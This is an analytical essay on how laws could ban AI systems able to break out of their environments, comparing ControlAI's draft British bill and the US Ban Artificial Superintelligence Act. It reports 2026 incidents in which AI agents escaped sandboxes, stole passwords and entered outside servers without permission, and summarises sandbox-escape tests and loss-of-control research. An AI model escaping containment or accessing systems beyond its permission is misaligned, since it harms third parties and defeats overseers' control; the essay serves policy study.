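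The main offence, in section 7, is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. These include any activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. It would be enough for a prosecutor to show that the developer meant the training to make a model better at breaking into computers by itself, even if the developer did not want a superintelligence and was nowhere near building one. The German rule on hacking tools, by contrast, requires the maker to have aimed at crime.

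Under ControlAI's draft, a developer accused of the intentional offence also cannot plead that the work was meant to do good, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research. A security company that trained a model to attack its clients' networks with their written consent would probably be guilty, because a model that can get into a consenting client's network can get into other people's too. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, compared with two years under current law for making a hacking tool for criminals.

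Section 7 also sets no minimum level of skill. Section 13 treats an improvement as material if an expert would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, but that definition applies only within section 13, and section 7 has no equivalent. On a literal reading, a student who tuned a small open-weight model on hacking puzzles could commit the same offence as a frontier developer. Under the draft, judges would consider the offender's role and seniority when sentencing, but these factors would not protect the student from conviction.

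Possessing or running a model that can break out is not in itself an offence. Section 9 forbids deploying or operating a model only if it is a superintelligence. A British company could therefore lawfully download and run a foreign open-weight model with strong hacking skills, as long as the company did not train it further in those skills and the model did not meet the definition of superintelligence.

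### Hacking skill that appears by accident

The draft extends the same offence to recklessness, which matters because improving a model's programming can also improve its hacking. A developer is reckless if its activities carried a substantial risk of leading to or facilitating a superintelligence, and it failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. The court must presume a substantial risk once the developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill. So a company whose general coding model turned out to be much better at hacking would already meet the first half of the test, and its guilt would depend on how careful it had been.

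The draft leaves much of the standard of care to the Home Secretary, who must issue regulations requiring developers to:

- filter training data to reduce material that could teach a precursor skill;
- avoid rewarding behaviour in training that contributes to one;
- identify and manage other abilities that could carry over into one.

The last requirement is the most far-reaching, because programming is the obvious ability that carries over into hacking and is also among the things customers most want from an AI system. The regulations would have to specify how developers should manage it, which could shape the whole British industry. Before issuing them, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment of the threats and explain how each precaution would reduce them and why the restrictions are no wider than necessary. Reviews would follow at least every six months. The regulations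 would use the negative procedure, under which they become law unless Parliament objects.

Breaking these rules would normally be enough to prove recklessness if the breach had a material connection to the risk. The court would also consider any extra precautions, except those meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence after it has been built. A stronger sandbox appears to be one of those exceptions. The draft thus rejects the main argument for regulating containment, because a developer could not defend careless training by showing that it had contained the resulting model well.

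To address the risk that developers will avoid looking for accidental abilities, ControlAI proposes a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution would not deter companies from reporting accidents. The Home Secretary would have to create it within six months of the Act's passage. The scheme would protect only companies that had taken prescribed precautions, so the developers with the most to hide might still not report. The offences would take effect after three months, which could leave developers exposed to prosecution for another three before the scheme existed.

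### Inspections, emergency orders and penalties

Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test a company's AI systems. They could bar the developer from watching the test or keeping its results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The Home Secretary could also order a company to suspend an activity if they reasonably believed that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity posed a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The draft requires no warrant for inspections and contains no right of appeal against a suspension. To challenge a suspension, a company would have to ask a court for judicial review, which mostly tests whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was correct.

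Section 29 comes closest to a ban on the capability itself. If a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary may order the developer or operator to stop using the system, even if nobody has broken any rule. The order can last six months and is renewable for further periods of up to six months, with reasons given to Parliament. Such an order could have applied to a model like OpenAI's prototype without proof of anyone's state of mind, but the government would have needed to learn of the model's ability in time.

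For the main offences, individuals face up to life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offence continues. The same penalties apply to anyone who intentionally works on automating AI research, a separate offence with no equivalent in existing law. An employee who takes part in an offence counts as having committed it, unless they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known about them and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. The employee must meet all three conditions, so a junior engineer who knew that a project aimed at better hacking would have no defence.

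After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the models, code, data and hardware involved. But the definition covers only items used in or produced by work on a superintelligence. Someone convicted of improving a much weaker model's hacking skill may not have worked on a superintelligence at all, and it is unclear whether the court could then destroy the model. A simpler error is that the section on fines for ignoring the training precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that imposes a duty on the Home Secretary. Parliamentary drafters could easily correct that reference, but the mismatch between an offence of improving a skill and remedies written for superintelligence would be harder to fix.

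The draft makes no exception for the security services or the military, and its prohibitions bind the Crown, so government hackers could not lawfully develop an autonomous intrusion system in Britain. The offences apply only if a substantial part of the work, or of its direction, takes place in the United Kingdom, so foreign governments and companies could still develop such systems abroad. To address this, ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year.

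### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. This account is based on their summaries and on press reports, which describe the bill's treatment of hacking differently.

The definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. Sanders and Casar's earlier version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have covered models already in use. The sponsors' later release, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as an AI that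 exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system that could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

The bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had made safety rules. The sponsors' summaries give no end date for the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI and spoke enthusiastically about medical uses, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

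After the pause, developers of advanced models would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing the model. The requirement to submit plans would cover internal prototypes, such as the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Hacking and shutdown resistance in the American bill

The sponsors' summaries list unauthorised cyberattacks and subverting shutdown commands as dangerous capabilities, and the new department would supervise their removal. A developer can only remove a capability that a model already has, so this part of the bill looks less like a ban than a requirement that developers remove dangerous capabilities once the department finds them.

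Other descriptions are stricter. A September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes shutdown resistance in the ban itself, along with the power to overthrow governments. On September 23, Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's report gives as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The report doesn't list hacking, but its list may be incomplete.

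If hacking counts as a precursor characteristic, a model that can break into computers would be illegal, but if it is only on the list for supervised removal, the model could continue to exist once its developer had dealt with the problem. The capacity to deceive humans is similarly hard to define, because any model that can play a bluffing game has some of it.

Removing the ability to conduct unauthorised attacks is also harder than it sounds, because attacking a stranger can require the same skill as attacking a consenting client. A developer could remove hacking skill altogether, but that would deprive defenders of a tool and might make the model worse at programming. Or it could train the model to refuse to attack without permission, which would change the model's propensity but leave the capability in place. The second option would be much more commercially acceptable, but it offers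 weaker protection if someone steals or retrains the model.

In urgent cases, the department could also order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide. ControlAI's draft includes a similar emergency order.

### Penalties and prospects in Congress

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide says these penalties would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by people unconnected to a company. If that is right, ordinary employees would be at less risk than under ControlAI's draft, which covers anyone who participates. Because recklessness would be enough, prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive wanted a forbidden system.

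Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A company could also lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Dissolving a major AI developer would hurt employees, customers and investors who had no part in the offence, so a government might hesitate to do it except after a disaster, and the lesser sanctions would probably matter more day to day.

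The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it that autumn. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a priority if they win back both chambers in the November midterms, but it would still have to survive a presidential veto.

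The bill could draw some support from outside the party's left. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon already both oppose data centres. But that is a different issue, and their agreement on it has not given the bill a Republican majority.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

Sanders's office based its case largely on the break-outs. In its September 3 release, the office cites the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and complains that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. It also quotes earlier promises by all three companies to pause or stop development if their technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe, and accuses them of racing ahead anyway. The sponsors conclude that voluntary promises fail when keeping them is expensive.

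The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but weaker evidence for the bill's central ban, because an AI can break into a server without exceeding human performance across most domains. The sponsors therefore also need to argue that an industry unable to contain today's models should not build far stronger ones. This argument is plausible, and it supports the pause more directly than it supports any particular definition of superintelligence. The release also describes the models as having violated the law, but arguably a better reason for new legislation is that it is hard to find a person who had the required intent.

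Some employees of the leading companies agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should gamble on it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support is notable because the bill could damage their employers, but it reflects their personal judgement about the risk and doesn't show whether the bill would reduce it.

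The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' worry, but its head, Brendan Steinhauser, did not endorse the ban. He said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for a "more measured approach". He did not say in his statement which provisions he would change. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

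Casar acknowledged a more specific objection, that the United States should not impose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Trump presents AI as a race with China, and on that view a pause at home would give China the lead. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair answer to people who want companies to regulate themselves, but it does not address foreign competition. The bill addresses that by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Those might take years to work, while the pause would start at once, so the objection still has force for anyone who believes a Chinese developer would overtake American ones in the meantime.

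Sanders also answered the charge of alarmism, telling reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be asleep at the wheel. The remark makes sense if mistakenly pausing would do much less harm than mistakenly continuing, but people who see AI as a race dispute that premise.

### The proposals side by side

The entries for the American bill follow its sponsors' summaries and press reports.

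| | *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI's draft British bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or act | Any AI's ability to break out of its environment | Training designed to improve independent hacking; reckless work that could lead to superintelligence; superintelligence itself | Superintelligence and some precursor abilities; supervised removal of hacking and shutdown resistance |
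| Stage | From development onwards | Development; deployment and operation only for superintelligence | Planning, development, distribution and deployment |
| Mental element | None in the condition as listed | Intention or recklessness | Recklessness, for individuals |
| Exemptions | None in the condition as listed | None for defence, research or the state; a narrow defence for individuals | AI below the "advanced" level escapes the pause |
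| Sanction | Left to national laws | Up to life in prison; fines of up to 10% of turnover; forfeiture | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution; forfeiture |

The proposed bans would have applied differently to the events of July 2026. The break-out condition in ControlAI's plan would have made it illegal for OpenAI's prototype to exist, but someone would first have had to discover what the prototype could do.

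Under ControlAI's draft bill, OpenAI would have committed the intentional offence if any of the prototype's training had aimed at better hacking and enough of the work took place in Britain. If none of the training had that aim, a prosecutor could still have pointed out that it sometimes rewarded agents for probing the infrastructure around them, which is the sort of thing the regulations would have to forbid. The ignored alerts would have been harder to use, because the draft treats a failure to act on warnings as evidence of recklessness about developing a superintelligence, and OpenAI's staff were deciding whether to continue a test. Running a test carelessly is an offence under the draft only if the test is also part of developing the system.

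The department proposed in the American bill could have intervened at that point, since it would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and could order a developer to disconnect one. But it would have needed the warnings that OpenAI's staff received, either because the company had a duty to report them or because inspectors had direct access to its monitoring.

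## Defining the forbidden capability

Whether an AI system can break out of its environment depends on the environment and on how many attempts it gets. A model may fail against one sandbox but escape another in minutes, or succeed only after 50 failures. A legal ban therefore has to define the conditions under which the ability to escape counts and how reliably the model must succeed.

### Ability as a probability

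The idea can be written as a probability:

$$p = P(\text{break-out} \mid M, S, D, E)$$

M is the model, S its scaffold, D the environment's defences, and E the effort allowed, such as the number of attempts and the computing power. The law would set a threshold t and ban any system for which p is at least t. The existing proposals contain no such formula, but anyone enforcing a capability ban would have to choose a value for each term.

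The choice of model most obviously affects the success rate. *How scary is Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could turn a flaw it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack about 1% of the time, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time. At these rates, a law with a 50% threshold for success on a single attempt would ban Mythos Preview and allow Opus 4.6. Attacking a browser is at most one step in a break-out, so these figures only illustrate how a threshold would work.

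More effort could put both models over the threshold. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, that chance is 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that misunderstands a flaw once will often misunderstand it again. OpenAI says that its models spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" (computing power used to run them) on finding a way to the internet. With a smaller compute budget, the same models might have failed in the same sandbox.

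The scaffold raises the question of what the law is measuring. In its report on the risks of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Opus 4.8, at developing attacks. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks because its filters detect them and hand them to the older model. If the law required tests of the finished product, Fable 5 would get credit for those filters. Testing only the trained parameters would be safer if thieves might copy them without the filters.

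Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, count the model, databases and some kinds of prompts as parts of an AI system. ControlAI's draft British bill defines an AI system as a system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified in advance. This definition leaves open whether an inspector should test the system with its filters and tools attached.

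Defences can matter even more than the model. Anthropic's models needed only an open connection, weak passwords and pages that required no login, whereas OpenAI's had to find an unknown flaw in the package service. Once a vendor fixes such a flaw, p falls, although the model is just as skilled. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the lesson of both cases is that the environments were unreliable. That is convincing for Anthropic's incidents but less so for OpenAI's, where the models' skill made the environment unreliable.

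The choice of D also determines whether the law bans a capability. starship006 quotes the condition in *A Narrow Path* as "No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment". Read literally, this refers to the environment the AI actually runs in. A developer could then comply by building a stronger sandbox, so the rule would require containment without limiting what the AI is able to do. To ban the ability itself, the law needs to use the same reference environment for every developer.

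ControlAI's later draft replaces the ability to break out of an environment with the ability to gain unauthorised access to networks and other infrastructure, but doesn't specify how well defended they are. Some machines on the internet always have weak passwords, so almost any competent agent has this ability to some degree.

The threshold t depends on how many copies will run. Even with a limit of 0.1% per agent, if 1,200 independent agents each had that chance of escaping, the chance that at least one got out would be about 70%. The law could avoid this by applying t to the whole group of agents that a developer intends to run together. People who think one escape could be catastrophic will want a very low t, which would ban many systems that would never have escaped.

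### Whose permission counts

Only whoever controls a computer can authorise an agent to access it, even if the agent's developer, the company running it or the user who sets its task appears to have given permission. Anthropic's test prompt, for example, asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information and set no limits on where to look, but Anthropic had no right to grant access to other companies' servers. An operator's instructions can restrict what an agent may do, but they cannot authorise it to access someone else's computer.

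Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's permissions from its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. An agent in a misconfigured sandbox with a working internet connection has an affordance without a permission if nobody has agreed that it may use the connection.

The problem is harder for penetration testers. A client can consent to an attack on its own systems, but those systems may run on rented servers or connect to suppliers that have not consented. A tester's written instructions could also contain misleading names, as in Anthropic's worst incident. The law could excuse a tester who reasonably relied on the client's word but still treat the access as unauthorised, so that the supplier keeps any claim for damages.

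If a ban also covered escapes into a developer's own network, the developer could try to avoid liability by approving an escape after it happened, because it grants the permission there. The law could prevent this by counting only permission that the developer had recorded before the run.

### Break-out and loss of control

Some legal texts refer to "loss of control" instead, but definitions of the term differ. Stix and colleagues compare the two definitions from the broadest consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, applies the term only when AI systems are outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that deletes a company's database against instructions may meet the European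 definition, but it does not meet the report's, because people can easily stop it.

The definitions also classify the attack on Hugging Face differently. OpenAI clearly could not reliably direct its agents during the attack, but it later deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so there was a path to regaining control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents as indications of loss of control, which is a looser standard than either definition.

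A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further in the European direction. Its list of scenarios, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, one that operates beyond its intended scope, and one that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". It is unclear whether every scenario on the list requires harm. If not, a chatbot that writes 600 words when its designer has set a limit of 500 would count as out of control. Such a broad definition may be tolerable in a bill that asks a government department to evaluate risks, but it would be a poor basis for prison sentences.

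Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. A "deviation" causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from an American government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Nothing public suggests that the Hugging Face attack came near $1.4 billion, so it would be a deviation. The scale is useful for deciding how to respond to an event, but less useful for a ban meant to prevent one, because a small intrusion and a disastrous one can start with the same flaw.

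People can also lose control of an AI system without any intrusion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising the system. The paper uses a method from safety engineering that treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, so an AI can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to an accident. The House of Lords Library describes the opposite case, in which someone deliberately designs a system to be hard to control, perhaps to protect it from interference.

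ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also includes escape from oversight in its proposed definition of superintelligence, which describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the definition joins these abilities with "and", a system that could escape oversight but not upend international stability would fall outside it.

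Unauthorised access is a better basis for a break-out ban than any of these definitions. The broad definitions cover ordinary software failures, and a law that applied only once there was no clear path to regaining control would come too late for anyone to enforce.

### Four places to draw the line

Of the four lines, only the capability line is based on checking directly for dangerous skill before a system has used it. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Developers already accept this principle in their voluntary policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies, and every policy in its original 2024 survey used capability thresholds.

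When a capability line errs, it typically bans a system that would never have misused its skill, along with everything useful the system does. The line is also difficult to set. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, argues that a capability-based approach is not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. It recommends restricting what AI systems can reach and what they may do there. The incidents of 2026 have since made the capability easier to demonstrate, but they have not established a threshold.

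If a ban covers only demonstrated acts, regulators don't have to judge what a system might do. An intrusion leaves logs and usually a victim, and everyone can know in advance that entering a stranger's server is forbidden. Research, testing and general programming remain lawful. However, violations may take a long time to appear. In its review, Anthropic found break-ins in only about one run in 23,500, so a regulator could have watched thousands of runs before seeing anything illegal. An intrusion can also reflect poor security more than the model's ability, since a weak agent can enter an unlocked system. Because every copy of a model has the same parameters, lawmakers would also have to decide whether one copy's intrusion made all the others illegal.

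Criminal law traditionally reserves its heaviest penalties for people who intend to do what it forbids, which favours defining the offence by the developer's purpose. Developers can comply by not pursuing the forbidden ability, and investigators can look for evidence of that aim in training tasks and rewards. Some weapons treaties also use a purpose test. An AI ban could require an aim to commit crimes, as laws on hacking tools do, or only an aim to produce a system that can break in. The first test would miss nearly every commercial developer, and the second would cover companies that build attack tools for defenders. Neither would cover skills that appear without anyone aiming for them.

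A proxy is something that tends to accompany the danger and is easier to measure. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can check it against records of chips and electricity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's frontier AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to ban models.

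ControlAI's draft uses compute in a similar way. Designated suppliers would have to record who received it, how much and, where known, for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report a suspected offence. The offence would still depend on what the developer was doing.

Compute is a poor guide to hacking skill. OpenAI describes the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but had earlier called the prototype "even more capable". A limit based on scale would treat the two alike. It would also miss a small model with specialised training, and would go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

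Lawmakers could combine a size threshold with capability bans. A British policy brief from ControlAI proposes a regulator that could enforce bans on particular capabilities even in models too small for general regulation. Only developers of models above the threshold would face routine oversight, but the bans would apply to everyone.

### Who would be caught

The four definitions give very different results for the same systems. For example, the capability rule might ban any model that, with its filters off, has at least a 10% chance of escaping a well-maintained standard sandbox within 100 attempts. The act rule would ban a system that has reached an outside computer without permission. The purpose rule would ban training meant to improve a system's ability to get into computers, and the proxy rule would ban training above 10²⁶ operations.

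| System | Capability | Act | Purpose | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that defeated a working sandbox | Probably banned | Banned | Depends on training records | Probably banned |
| Model that used a misconfigured sandbox's open connection | Unknown without a test | Banned | Lawful if hacking was not a training aim | Probably banned |
| Penetration-testing agent that stays within its client's permission | Banned if skilled enough | Lawful | Banned | Lawful if small |
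| General coding model never trained for hacking | Banned if the skill emerged anyway | Lawful until it breaks in | Lawful | Banned if large |

The first system resembles OpenAI's prototype. Its escape is strong evidence of skill, but it involved many agents and a lot of computing power, so it does not prove a 10% chance of escaping within 100 attempts. Even this model would need a test. How the purpose rule applies to it depends on whether the training records show that any of its training was meant to improve its hacking.

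The second is modelled on Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a real company's database through an open connection. That does not show whether it could defeat a closed one. Anthropic had tried to weaken this model's hacking skills. "During its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities," the company wrote, as quoted by ITPro. Under a purpose rule, the model responsible for Anthropic's most serious incident would therefore look like a good example of restraint.

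The penetration-testing agent has harmed nobody, but it is the only one of the four that the purpose rule clearly bans. An exemption for authorised testing would protect it, but any developer might then call its work testing. A licence tied to named clients would be harder to abuse. Developers already distinguish between users in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes automatic blocks on high-risk requests alongside a Cyber Verification Program.

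Coding models are the hardest case for supporters of a ban. A coding model that has become good at breaking into computer systems is as dangerous to a badly defended company as a model trained to do so, even though its developer may only have been trying to make it a better programmer.

Only the act rule bans both systems that did harm and allows both that did not, but it applies only after the harm has happened. The capability rule would stop more danger in advance, but it would also ban useful systems. It might also allow the second model unless the law added a test against poorly defended targets, and that test would extend the ban to many more agents.

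### Can hacking skill be separated from programming?

Someone who repairs software needs much of an attacker's skill. Both read the code, look for an input its author did not foresee, and run the program on it to see what breaks. The repairer then changes the code, while the attacker uses the fault to take control of the machine. Critics of a capability ban therefore object that it would make AI worse at writing and repairing software, including the software that keeps attackers out.

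Before the break-outs, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warned that an AI that can write better code might also be able to write code to copy itself. The warning was hypothetical. Mythos Preview provided better evidence in 2026. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote, according to Claw Times. The company attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

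Claw Times reports that Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox attacks in several hundred tries, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, Mythos Preview took control of ten fully patched programs. The developer says it did "not explicitly" train this skill, but that doesn't mean it filtered security material out of the training data, so such material may have contributed.

ControlAI largely concedes the connection, since the training precautions in its draft extend to abilities that are likely to bring "transferable gains" in hacking.

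Defenders benefit too. ITPro reports that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of large technology and finance companies so they could repair their systems first. But *How scary is Claude Mythos* says that Anthropic could describe only about 1% of the flaws at the time, because only that share had been patched. Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them, so an attacker with a similar model would have had many unpatched flaws to exploit.

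Opus 4.7 is the best evidence that developers might separate coding skill from hacking skill. The Decoder reports that its coding improved greatly even though Anthropic tried to limit its hacking. But Anthropic called the effort an experiment, and Opus 4.7 being worse at hacking than Mythos Preview doesn't show that it worked, because Opus 4.7 was less capable overall. A convincing test would compare two versions of the same model, only one of them trained to limit hacking. Even after Anthropic's effort, Opus 4.7 could still break into a real company through basic weaknesses.

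Another reply is to draw the line later in an attack. A programmer may need to find and demonstrate a flaw, but does not need to steal passwords, take over administrator accounts or move from one server to the next. OpenAI's agents did all of these. ControlAI's draft moves in this direction by covering only systems that can gain access "independently". A law could allow a model that finds flaws under a programmer's direction and forbid one that can carry out a whole intrusion alone. Separating the two is difficult because long intrusions depend on planning and persistence, which customers also want for long programming jobs.

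Developers can also separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, instead of trying to separate the skills, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's filters. This keeps most of the programming benefit but does not ban the capability itself, because the underlying model still has it.

Some supporters of a ban would give up excellent AI programmers if nobody can build one without also building an excellent intruder. That is consistent with their view of the stakes, but a ban in one country would take the tools away from its defenders, while attackers elsewhere might still have them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models by attacking them, expected other developers to release comparable systems within six to 18 months, according to Claw Times.

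The objection is therefore strong against any ban on skill at finding flaws. It is weaker against a ban that covers only systems with a high ability to carry out intrusions without human help, because such a ban would hinder ordinary programming less, though nobody has measured how much less.

### The rule against vague crimes

American courts can strike down a criminal law as a violation of due process if it is too vague. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court said a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess" at its meaning. The rule gives people fair warning of what is illegal and stops police and prosecutors from deciding case by case what counts as a crime.

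*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a court could strike down a capability ban as too vague. The case concerned a provision that increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime, and estimate its risk. The Court held the provision void because it left unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was enough.

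A bare ban on AI "capable of breaking out" has both problems. A judge would have to imagine an ordinary sandbox, scaffold and amount of effort (S, D and E in the formula) and then guess the threshold. In *Johnson*, the Court added that it did not generally object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A ban that named a reference environment, a budget and a value for t would be much safer from a vagueness challenge, because the court would judge the result of an actual test.

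The other definitions are less open to a vagueness challenge, because an act rule concerns a real event and a compute limit is a number. Including purpose in the definition also helps. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It noted that requiring knowledge or intent can reduce vagueness, and that businesses can be expected to find out what the rules are. But it also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones, so the case offers limited support for a law that threatens decades in prison.

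British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what they forbid. The European Court of Human Rights allows some vagueness when the defendant is a professional. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that counted as medicines, partly because someone in his position could have taken legal advice. The same reasoning would count against an AI developer with a legal department.

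The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, although private members' bills rarely become law. The bill lets ministers prescribe test methods and thresholds as evidence that a hacking skill has materially improved, but that evidence is not conclusive. A developer could stay below the official threshold and still face prosecution because an expert disagreed with that threshold. Making it binding would give developers clearer warning, but would also encourage them to train models to pass that particular test.

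Even if the threshold is clear, developers cannot know exactly how skilled a model will be before they train it, so a law against creating a model above the threshold could punish a result that nobody foresaw. Criminal liability could instead begin when a developer keeps or runs a model after a prescribed test shows that it exceeds the threshold. The developer would then know which model was illegal and what to do about it. The law would also have to make the test compulsory, so that companies could not avoid liability by skipping it.

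## Testing whether a model has the capability

Most public test results that a court or regulator could use to enforce a capability ban come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The tests are now good at showing that a strong model is dangerous but much worse at showing that a weaker one is safe.

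### What a court would need to know

Someone other than the original tester must be able to repeat the test with the same model version, scaffold and target. The test also needs a success criterion that leaves little to judgement. Testers usually hide a string of characters, called a flag, where the agent can reach it only by succeeding, and software checks whether the agent has submitted it.

The court would also need a record of how hard the testers tried, because a weak effort can make a capable model look safe. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance, which includes removing safeguards, supplying good tools and allowing enough tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A prosecutor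 would need at least as much detail as the British and American institutes gave when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. Their report, on the website of the American standards agency NIST (2024), has separate parts on the design of the agent, the number and cost of attempts, the model's settings and the statistical uncertainty.

### Getting out of a sandbox

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents the test that comes closest to the wording of a break-out ban. The agent knows that its task is to escape, so the test measures capability. The sandbox is a container, a common and lightweight kind that shares the core of its host machine's operating system. The researchers put a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks and ran each container inside a separate virtual machine, so an agent that gets out is still enclosed.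 To succeed, the agent must retrieve a flag from outside the container.

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The models did well on tasks involving common configuration mistakes, but none solved a task at the two highest levels of difficulty. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

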